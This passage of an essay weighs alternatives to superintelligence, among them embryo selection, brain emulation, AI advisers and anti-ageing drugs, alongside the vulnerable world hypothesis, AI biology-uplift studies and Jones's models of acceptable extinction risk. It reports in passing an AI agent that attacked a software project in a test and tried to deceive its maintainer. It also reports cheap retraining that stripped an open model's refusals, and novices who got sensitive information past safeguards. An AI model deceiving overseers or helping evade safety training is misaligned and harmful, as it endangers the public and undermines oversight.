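Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves R² because the genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population. The last term, k, is how many standard deviations the best embryo typically is above the average of the embryos. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

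| Share of IQ variation explained (R²) | Gain from 5 embryos | From 10 | From 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 4% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 |

The published estimates differ mainly in R². In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the embryos, which is equivalent to the top row. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports their figure of 11.5 points for the best of ten. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, on Gwern's website, put the ceiling at 9 points because common genetic variants seemed to explain about a third of the variation in test scores.

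A later paper, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, lowers the ceiling again, to 6 points, using a large study of siblings that puts the share at 14%. Scores often predict less well within a family because they partly reflect the parents' ancestry and the home they provide, which siblings share. Better intelligence tests might raise the ceiling somewhat, since a short, noisy test hides some of the genetic effect.

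*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest polygenic score out of five would gain about 2.5 IQ points, using the scores available at the time. A person's IQ score can easily change by more than that between two tests a month apart. After allowing for embryos that fail to implant or miscarry, an analysis on Gwern's website estimated gains of only 0.4 to 0.7 points for two groups of real patients.

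None of this would produce anyone smarter than Einstein. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a sequel that looks for ways enhancement could backfire, defines strong enhancement as 30 to 50 IQ points, far more than any gain in the table. Reaching that would probably take iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat this for many generations without anyone being born. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, but thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large changes.

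The main obstacle is that nobody can yet take human cells reliably through the whole cycle. According to the analysis on Gwern's website, solving this is likely to take more than ten years and may take decades. The first children would then need 15 to 20 years to grow up, so enhanced researchers are unlikely to contribute much before the 2050s.

*Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* concedes that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years, but argues that accelerating it is still worthwhile. Suppose AGI would be fatal and has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and that acceleration would let enhanced people make the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50. This would save the world if AGI would otherwise have arrived between those years, and the chance of that is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year,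 that chance falls to about 1%.

The arithmetic is right, but it also means that the plan depends heavily on a halt. If the chance of AGI is 10% a year, the chance of getting through even 30 years without it is about 4%. The same essay expresses doubt that AGI is close, on the grounds that today's systems got most of their abilities by copying human work. That argument is harder to accept after 2026, when AI proved theorems that no human had proved.

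Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but nobody has a method likely to produce a large gain. Adult brains are less flexible, the skull and the blood–brain barrier make them hard to reach, and each experiment might take a year to yield one data point. According to the essay, this approach would probably also take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

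Enhanced people might also increase the risk from AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that theoretical AI research depends on difficult ideas, which very clever people would supply. Regulation depends more on persuasion and negotiation by adults who are already alive, so research could advance faster than regulation. The earlier essay argues that cleverer researchers would see the danger and stop. I find that unconvincing, because Amodei understands the danger well enough to have written a long essay about it and still runs a company that builds frontier AI.

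The main ethical objection is that selecting children for intelligence would revive eugenics and widen inequality. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group behind the 2019 estimate, also warns that the genes associated with higher IQ overlap with those for anorexia and autism, and that the scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry. Doctors are wary of polygenic screening even for disease. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which examined breast cancer risk, does not recommend routinely choosing embryos by polygenic screening alone, partly because its long-term effects on children's health are unknown. Another objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's plan is that a child cannot agree in advance to become an alignment researcher.

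### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. If it worked, the program would think and remember as the original person did, and would begin with human motives. It could also be copied many times and run faster than a brain. A thousand copies of one researcher, each running at a hundred times human speed, would do 100,000 years of work in a year. Bostrom mentions that people who moved into computers and kept backups could live far longer than the 1,400 years he assumes for rejuvenated bodies.

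Brain mapping has improved quickly but is still very far from this. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. The data took up 1.6 petabytes. A human brain has over a million times the volume of that sample, so a scan at the same level of detail would need nearly two million petabytes.

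A wiring diagram is also not enough to emulate a brain, because it doesn't fully show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning. Researchers have had a nearly complete diagram of a tiny worm's 302 neurons since 1986 and still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. A diagram without those details can still be useful. A simple simulation of the fly's wiring correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to the taste of sugar. Emulating a person is probably at least decades away, unless AI greatly speeds up the work. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* predicts that emulation will take longer than genetic enhancement and calls it very dangerous.

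In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that research on brain emulation might lead to AI first, because scientists might learn enough about how the brain works to build machines inspired by it before they could copy a whole person. Such machines could have the brain's abilities without a human being's motives. Even a successful emulation might not be an alternative to superintelligence, because one that did 100,000 years of expert work in a year would come close to meeting Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence.

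The main ethical objection is that the emulations might be conscious. If they were, the early failures might suffer, and whoever owned the computer could copy, pause or delete a person.

### AI that helps people think

A calculator gives people the right answer without making them better at arithmetic. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023) uses "intellectual augmentation" for any technology that improves someone's decisions or mental performance, and "enhancement" only for augmentation that changes how the person functions. Most help from AI today is augmentation without enhancement, and people lose it when they lose access to the AI.

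Some proposed AI advisers would do more to improve the user's own thinking. One would warn people when tiredness or bias might be affecting a moral decision. Another would use Socratic questioning to help them reason more carefully. Simpler advisers already help doctors and investors. Advisers are the quickest route to some benefit, but the best advice may require AI that surpasses every human expert in its field. The main ethical objection is that an adviser could steer people towards whatever benefits the company that sells it. Erler and Müller suggest certifying advisers and requiring them to justify each recommendation in detail.

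Brain–computer interfaces could eventually go further. Implants already let some paralysed people control a tablet or a robotic arm with their thoughts. Elon Musk hopes that later versions will give people superhuman intelligence, but Erler and Müller note that it is much less clear how they would do this. Surgery can cause bleeding, infection and brain damage, and each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes might take years. Large gains in general intelligence are therefore unlikely soon. Employers or armies might also pressure people to accept a device. Some Chinese schools have already tried headbands meant to measure pupils' attention, although researchers question whether they work.

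In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's FAIR laboratory, apply the idea of augmentation to AI research. They object to AI that improves itself without human involvement. They want developers to train AI specifically to work with human researchers, from choosing a problem to designing experiments and analysing failures. They also want developers to create tests that measure how well AI does this. People would learn from the work too and could steer it at each step.

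Weston and Foerster still aim at a form of superintelligence. "Co-superintelligence" means that AI helps people exceed their present abilities, but they also expect success to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Their proposal changes how the world reaches superintelligence and who is involved.

They argue that collaboration would be faster as well as safer, because people and AI are good at different things. This is plausible while people still contribute something the AI lacks. But they also expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and each human step would then slow the work, as Gwern argues. At Anthropic in 2026, people still took part in nearly all AI research, but human review had already become a bottleneck. Co-improvement can start immediately. Its main obstacle is keeping people involved once it is faster to leave them out. The main ethical objection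 is that it would speed up work on superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe.

### Treating ageing without superintelligence

Medicine could provide some of the promised extra years of life without making anyone cleverer. The best recent evidence in humans shows small effects. In DO-HEALTH, a trial in five European countries, 2,157 people aged 70 or over took various combinations of omega-3, vitamin D and exercise, or a placebo, for three years. A 2025 analysis of 777 Swiss participants used epigenetic clocks, which estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA. On three of the four clocks, omega-3 slowed ageing by about three to four months over the three years.

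An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Being three months younger on the clock would therefore reduce the yearly risk of death by about 2%, if it meant being three months younger in every way that affects survival. But nobody has shown that treatments which slow these clocks make people live longer, so the clocks are not yet the reliable biomarker that Amodei hopes for.

Rapamycin, which lengthens the lives of mice, has had modest results in people. In PEARL, a 48-week trial published in 2025, low weekly doses appeared fairly safe. They did not significantly reduce fat around the organs, the trial's main measure, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. The trial was far too small and short to detect an effect on lifespan.

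The evidence on deaths is stronger for semaglutide, an ordinary drug sold as Wegovy. In a trial of more than 17,000 overweight people with heart disease, published in 2023, those who took it were 19% less likely to die over about three years. Being about two and a half years younger would lower the risk of death by the same amount. The drug may do this by treating obesity and heart disease rather than by slowing ageing.

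Bostrom's 1,400-year life expectancy would require far more. About 2% of 70-year-olds in rich countries die each year. Lowering that to a healthy 20-year-old's 0.07% would be a cut of more than 96%, which by the eight-year rule is like making them 39 years younger. Even much smaller reductions would save many lives and weaken the case for haste.

Some researchers hope to reverse ageing in cells instead of slowing it. In partial reprogramming, they briefly switch on genes that make old cells behave more like young ones without changing the cells' type. In January 2026, the FDA allowed Life Biosciences to begin a first human trial, mainly to test safety, in people with damaged optic nerves. The eye is a sensible place to start because doctors can treat a small area and watch it closely. Treating the whole body would be much harder, partly because reprogramming that goes too far can cause tumours.

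Existing drugs can lower some people's mortality now, but large reductions for everyone are probably decades away unless AI or a good biomarker speeds up the trials. The usual ethical objections are that the rich would get longer lives first and that powerful people could keep power for longer. Early access for the rich is a weak reason to withhold a treatment that could later become cheap, but a dictator who did not age would be a serious problem even if everyone had the same medicine.

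## Dangers that remain if superintelligence is never built

Even if researchers got new antibiotics, a good biomarker for ageing and cheap energy from AI that stayed below superintelligence and did what its users asked, the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the world could still be in great danger, because some users would ask for terrible things. A doomsday cult, for example, could use an entirely obedient machine to ruinous effect. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he argues that the amount of power an AI system confers, whether on its user or on itself, matters most.

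### Knowledge that heals and kills

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) begins its argument with the history of physics. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern biomedicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how people could have had only the good results. Biology has the same problem. Some gene therapies are carried into the body by modified viruses, so researchers who improve them have to learn how viruses evade the immune system. Learning to make a virus safer usually also teaches researchers something about how to make it more dangerous.

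Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, thinks this protection is unstable. Armies and some companies will want models without restrictions, and removing the restrictions can be cheap. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available language model so that it gave far more help to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen compares building a safe AI system to making matches that cannot start a dangerous fire. People never managed to make such matches, so they made buildings harder to burn.

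Nielsen writes mainly about superintelligence, but his argument applies to any AI that greatly speeds up discovery, including Scientist AI, which would supply knowledge without acting on it. The argument may also apply to enhanced humans. In 2025 Nielsen thought that making people smarter would probably increase the danger, but by 2026 he was no longer sure.

Nielsen's greatest fear is a "recipe for ruin", a set of instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one. Nielsen expects people to discover one eventually if institutions stay as they are, but admits that this rests partly on intuition. He also notes that if people can already describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence. That makes it hard to prove that superintelligence would find worse routes, but it is a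 reason to worry about less capable AI.

Human scientists came up with the idea of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might not recognise them, and they could spread unchecked. Many of the scientists working towards mirror life saw the danger early, published a warning and stopped. Such foresight can prevent harm when few people have the necessary skill, but it is less effective once AI can supply that skill to anyone.

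### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, cities might not have survived the twentieth century.

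Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the worst crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology ever threatened extinction.

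Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless preventive policing and global governance become much stronger. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. One danger is that weapons of mass destruction could become easy for individuals to make. If one person in a million wanted to destroy civilisation, there would be about 8,000 such people. Halving their number might reduce the risk from these weapons by only 5–10%, because for many possible weapons the remaining 4,000 people would be more than enough to cause the destruction.

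Stopping short of superintelligence would probably slow the invention of new technologies, but it would not remove the risk that one of them devastates civilization. How much danger remains depends on what less capable AI can help people do.

### What the AI of 2025 and 2026 has done

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used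 in gene therapy.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is only mildly reassuring. So few people succeeded that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis pooled the five and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested were also well over a year old by the end of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

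AI made much more difference on biology problems that could be solved on a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on these problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

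The two studies suggest that a lack of practical skill now hinders would-be terrorists more than a lack of knowledge. It also slows medical research. Amodei's virtual biologist would direct laboratory equipment, and a robotic laboratory that made up for a scientist's lack of skill could do the same for a terrorist. Gaining the medical benefits of advanced AI may therefore require removing one of the main protections that the trial found. Governments could still control who used the robotic laboratories, which are easier to guard than knowledge.

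AI has already produced a great deal of potentially dangerous knowledge about flaws in software. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another count found 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but says that the share attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar share for flaws found by AI, with attackers having exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

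When the number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays constant, the number exploited still doubles, to about 1,400 instead of 670. Other counts show a smaller rise. Researchers at Cisco found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Attackers also seem to be getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*).

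Still, this is much less harm than the number of flaws would suggest, and much of the AI search for flaws is useful because programmers can fix what it finds. Biological weaknesses are harder to fix, because nobody can update millions of immune systems overnight the way a software company can update millions of computers.

Some of the danger comes from the AI systems themselves. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had attacked a real software project during a test and tried to deceive the project's maintainer, though no harm resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*).

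### Losing power to a few people, or to nobody in particular

Bostrom thinks that only very effective policing and global governance could protect a vulnerable world in general, and that for some technologies this would mean watching everyone all the time. This has serious downsides, as he acknowledges, because an authority with enough power to prevent every attack could also suppress all protest.

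Obedient AI would make such an authority more dangerous. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, some of whom refuse orders or change sides. AI that could do their work might never refuse. A regime that used it to stay in power forever would cause an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre warns that advanced AI could concentrate power in a few companies, in governments or in the AI systems themselves. He would first rule out building superintelligence, but he thinks the systems he would allow need further safeguards. He suggests publicly owned AI developers, payments to the people whose data trained the models, and AI assistants with a duty to put their users' interests first. Letting everyone download the most powerful models might spread power more directly, but people could then remove the safety measures. Steps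 to prevent dictatorship can therefore make it easier to use AI to poison people, and vice versa.

Nielsen hopes that better design can ease this conflict. With the right encryption, for example, a company could screen synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences without learning what its customers ordered. He admits that nobody yet knows how to make surveillance in general safe from abuse.

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which this could end in extinction. Companies let AI handle their correspondence because customers prefer it. Robots become cheap and likeable, and some countries give them legal rights. Politicians promise to follow their AI advisers, and the economy improves. Eventually robots do most of the producing and consuming. Farmland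 then earns more from solar panels than from crops, and people starve although nobody set out to kill them.

Voters would have many chances to stop this, most obviously by refusing to let machines own property or vote. The story also includes machines that far surpass people at politics, which might count as superintelligent. But the early stages need only AI and robots that do most jobs more cheaply than people. Governments now need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as workers, which gives ordinary people some bargaining power. People could lose much of that power long before anyone built a superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), whom Critch and Tsimerman cite, describe a similar gradual loss of control over politics, the economy and culture.

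Aguirre expects AI tools to displace a huge amount of labour over a period of years, even with his limits on autonomous AI. The limits would slow the displacement, since companies would still need people to direct the tools.

### Building the defences first

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed one response, which is to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack. He calls this "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several things, including defence and decentralisation. He prefers defences that people can use without handing power to a central authority. Such defences would avoid some of the problems with Bostrom's global policing.

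The idea is close to Bostrom's older principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Even someone who believes that people will eventually invent everything possible can accept the principle, because a vaccine is much more useful if it arrives before the virus.

Clean indoor air is a good example. Suppose each person infected with a new virus would normally infect 2.5 others, and 80% of those infections come from shared indoor air. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps then reduce the amount of virus in that air to a sixth. If infections fall in proportion, each infected person will infect

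2.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 / 6) ≈ 0.83

others, and the outbreak will die out. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how a defence can work before anyone has identified the virus or caught the person who released it. The same equipment would prevent colds and flu in the meantime.

Clean air would not stop a virus as contagious as measles, where each case can lead to about 15 more. The same equipment would cut those 15 new cases to 5. Growing from one case to a million would then take about nine rounds of infection instead of about five, which might give vaccine makers several more weeks. Clean air would not protect against a pathogen that spread through food or water.

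Protecting most buildings would be expensive, but societies already pay for something similar. Nielsen notes that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, or nearly $1,000 per person. Fire codes require much of that spending. Markets supply safety well when customers can see the danger and would suffer the harm themselves, as in aviation, where deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. They supply less of it when the benefits go to strangers. A restaurant owner pays for air filters, but many of the people the filters protect will never visit the restaurant.

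Defences also take time to build. An AI system might design a virus in a day, while refitting a country's schools and offices could take decades. Slower AI progress would therefore make d/acc more likely to succeed. But Bostrom points out that inventing defences first is not a lasting solution if attack remains easier than defence however advanced technology becomes.

### What an aligned superintelligence might prevent

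These dangers could be a reason to build superintelligence, since an aligned one might design vaccines within hours, notice attacks in preparation and help states avoid war. But Nielsen's argument implies that it would speed up the discovery of weapons as well as defences. To keep people safe, it might have to control what everyone else could build, which would concentrate power to an extreme degree.

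Even if superintelligence would remove every other threat, the value of having it soon depends on how large those threats are. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, from nuclear war at about one in a thousand, and from all natural causes at about one in ten thousand. The risks other than AI add up to roughly 9%, much of it from unforeseen technologies.

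*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported lower figures from a tournament that asked about extinction by 2100. The median expert gave 6% for all causes and 3% for AI. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave medians of 1% and 0.38%. That leaves a risk from other causes of very roughly 3% according to the experts and 0.6% according to the superforecasters.

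| Estimate | Risk from causes other than AI | Cost of a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ord (existential risk) | 9% in a century | 0.9 percentage points |
| Experts (extinction) | 3% by 2100 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters (extinction) | 0.6% by 2100 | 0.1 |

The last column assumes that the risk is spread evenly over time and that superintelligence would end it at once. Even on Ord's figures, then, a ten-year delay improves humanity's chance of survival if it lowers the risk from superintelligence by more than about one percentage point. All these figures are educated guesses, and lesser AI could make the other risks worse than the forecasters expected. But if waiting could make superintelligence much safer, the other risks would have to be many times larger to justify rushing to build it while it had a 10% chance of killing everyone.

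The argument is much stronger against never building superintelligence. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 9% a century, humanity would have only about a 39% chance of avoiding one for a thousand years. Nearly all of that risk comes from human activity, though, so better defences and fewer weapons could reduce it without superintelligence. If only the natural risks Ord estimates remained, the chance would be about 99.9%.

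## How much extinction risk growth and longer life could justify

Most people who want superintelligence want it more for the wealth and longer life it could bring than for ending other dangers. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how high a risk of extinction those gains could justify. Like most economists, he imagines a planner who decides for everyone and wants the best result on average.

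### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simplest model, an AI makes consumption per person grow at a yearly rate g but has a chance d of killing everyone each year it runs. A planner chooses how many years, T, to run it before switching it off for good. Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that if people survive, they then consume the same amount every year forever.

Let u(c) be how good a year of life is for someone who consumes c, with death counting as zero. If consumption today is 1, the planner chooses T to maximise

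e^(−dT) × u(e^(gT)).

The first part is the chance of survival and the second is how good life is for the survivors. One more year of running the AI costs d × u(c), the chance of losing everything. It gains g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption multiplied by what a little more consumption is worth. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which is when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / d.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US government agencies use about the same figure. A typical 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so each year is worth $250,000, or roughly six times what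 an average American consumes in a year.

Suppose g is 10% and d is 1%. The planner then runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six at the start. How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With log utility, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, and a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to its starting level. This reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, or when consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about one in three.

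The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. It is 1 for log utility. If it is 2, u(c) is 7 − 1/c and a year of life is worth 7c − 1. The value of a year of life then rises from 6 to 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%, so the planner switches the AI off after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction.

The difference comes from diminishing returns to consumption. Jones remarked in a 2025 talk that people need more years to enjoy what they have, rather than a fourth flat-screen TV. At a risk aversion of 2, a year of life today scores 6. Ten times the consumption would raise the score to 6.9, and infinite consumption only to 7.

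If the yearly extinction risk d doubles to 2%, the ratio g/d falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so even a planner with log utility never starts. At the lower risk, the same planner accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. The result therefore depends heavily on the two risk rates, which Jones says are "completely made up".

### Why longer life justifies more risk than wealth does

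Jones's second model calculates a risk cutoff, the highest one-time chance of extinction at which launching the AI is still better than never launching it, so it needs no estimate of the actual risk. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the yearly chance of dying may halve, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years.

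At a risk aversion of 2, total welfare in this model is proportional to

7/r − 1/(r + g).

The planner discounts the future at a rate r, which Jones sets at 1% plus the yearly chance of dying, or 2% in total. The world without AI has a score of 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325, and a world with infinite consumption has a score of 7/0.02 = 350. The planner should launch if the chance of survival times 350 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable extinction risk is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. If the AI also halves mortality, r falls to 1.5%, the score with AI rises to about 467, and the highest acceptable risk rises to 30%.

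| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones's planner counts people who are not yet born, but the cutoffs would be the same if the planner counted only people alive now and discounted their future by 1% a year.

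Longer life avoids diminishing returns because it adds years instead of improving them. A year's score can't exceed 7 however rich people become, but a second century of life adds as many good years as the first. Jones says that mortality gains are "in the same units" as extinction risk. For any one person, a drug that removes a 0.5% yearly chance of dying improves survival as much as removing a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction.

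He gives a simpler example without discounting, in which the same number of people are born each year and all live to the same age. Doubling that age doubles the total amount of life, so a planner who wants as much good life as possible would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to double lifespans.

Caring more about the future therefore lowers one cutoff and raises the other. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that r starts at 0.55% instead of 2%, the cutoff for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of value. The cutoff with halved mortality rises to 91%. This partly reflects extra people as well as longer lives, because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever.

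### If lesser AI already brings the longer lives

In these models, the world without the risky AI has ordinary growth and ordinary mortality. If AI short of superintelligence could halve mortality, people would have the longer lives already, and only the extra wealth would be left to justify the risk of superintelligence. Jones doesn't work out this case, so the calculations that follow are not his, but his paper has a formula that fits it. When mortality is the same either way and superintelligence brings infinite consumption,

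cutoff = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g/r).

Here γ is risk aversion, v is the value of a year of life and g is growth without superintelligence. With γ at 2, v at 6, g at 2% and r at 1.5%, the cutoff is 1/7 × 1/2.33, or about 6%. The first fraction is small because the value of a year of life can rise only from 6 to 7. The second lowers the cutoff further because ordinary growth would eventually bring most of that improvement anyway.

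The acceptable risk thus falls from 30% to about 6%. A planner who thought superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone would launch it in Jones's original case, but not if lesser AI had already halved mortality. Longer life accounts for most of the 30%, since halving mortality would justify a risk of about 26% even if growth stayed at 2%.

The same model gives other cutoffs if lesser AI achieves less or more than this, or if superintelligence could extend life much further.

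| What lesser AI achieves | What the world has with superintelligence | Cutoff at risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 30% |
| Mortality down by a quarter | Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 20% |
| Mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 6% |
| Mortality halved, 10% growth | Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 2% |
| Mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality of a healthy 20-year-old | 33% |

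The last row gives the best argument for superintelligence. If superintelligence could lower everyone's yearly chance of dying to the 0.07% that Bostrom hopes for, and lesser AI could not, people would live far longer with superintelligence, and the planner would accept a high risk of extinction to get it. The case for separation therefore depends heavily on whether lesser AI can treat ageing, and much less on whether it can make people rich.

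The 6% cutoff applies if humanity faces no other risk of extinction. Ord estimates the risk from causes other than AI at about 9% a century. If that risk would continue without superintelligence but end with it, the cutoff would be about 12%. Using the superforecasters' much lower estimate, the cutoff would be between 6% and 7%.

### Pausing, or paying for safety

Jones's second model offers only a choice between launching now and never launching, whereas Bostrom models when to launch. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, Tom Houlden (2024) adds pauses to Jones's first model. He also lets the economy grow by 2% a year when the AI is off, so the AI adds eight percentage points of growth instead of ten. As a result, with nearly log utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. Under some other settings, an AI that was worth running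 is no longer worth starting.

Houlden then considers a six-month pause before running an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If safety research during the pause cut the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%, the pause usually did slightly more harm than good, because it delayed the growth. It helped only when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the planner cared a lot about the future or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. At best, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses were around 0.4%.

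He also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by about 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile in only a few cases, including one where a 13-year pause cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction because the code had returned answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed. The model assumes that safety research makes steady progress during a pause, and that nobody else builds the AI in the meantime.

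Jones considers the cost of reducing the risk in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Jones puts no value on future generations in this argument.

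Jones's model assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years and that spending could remove up to half of that risk. Spending a full year's national output would achieve half of that possible reduction. Jones calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of its output every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

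The 15.8% looks too high by the paper's own figures. Spending that much for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model apparently includes the cost of only one year of spending instead of ten. With all ten years included, optimal spending in this example would be zero.

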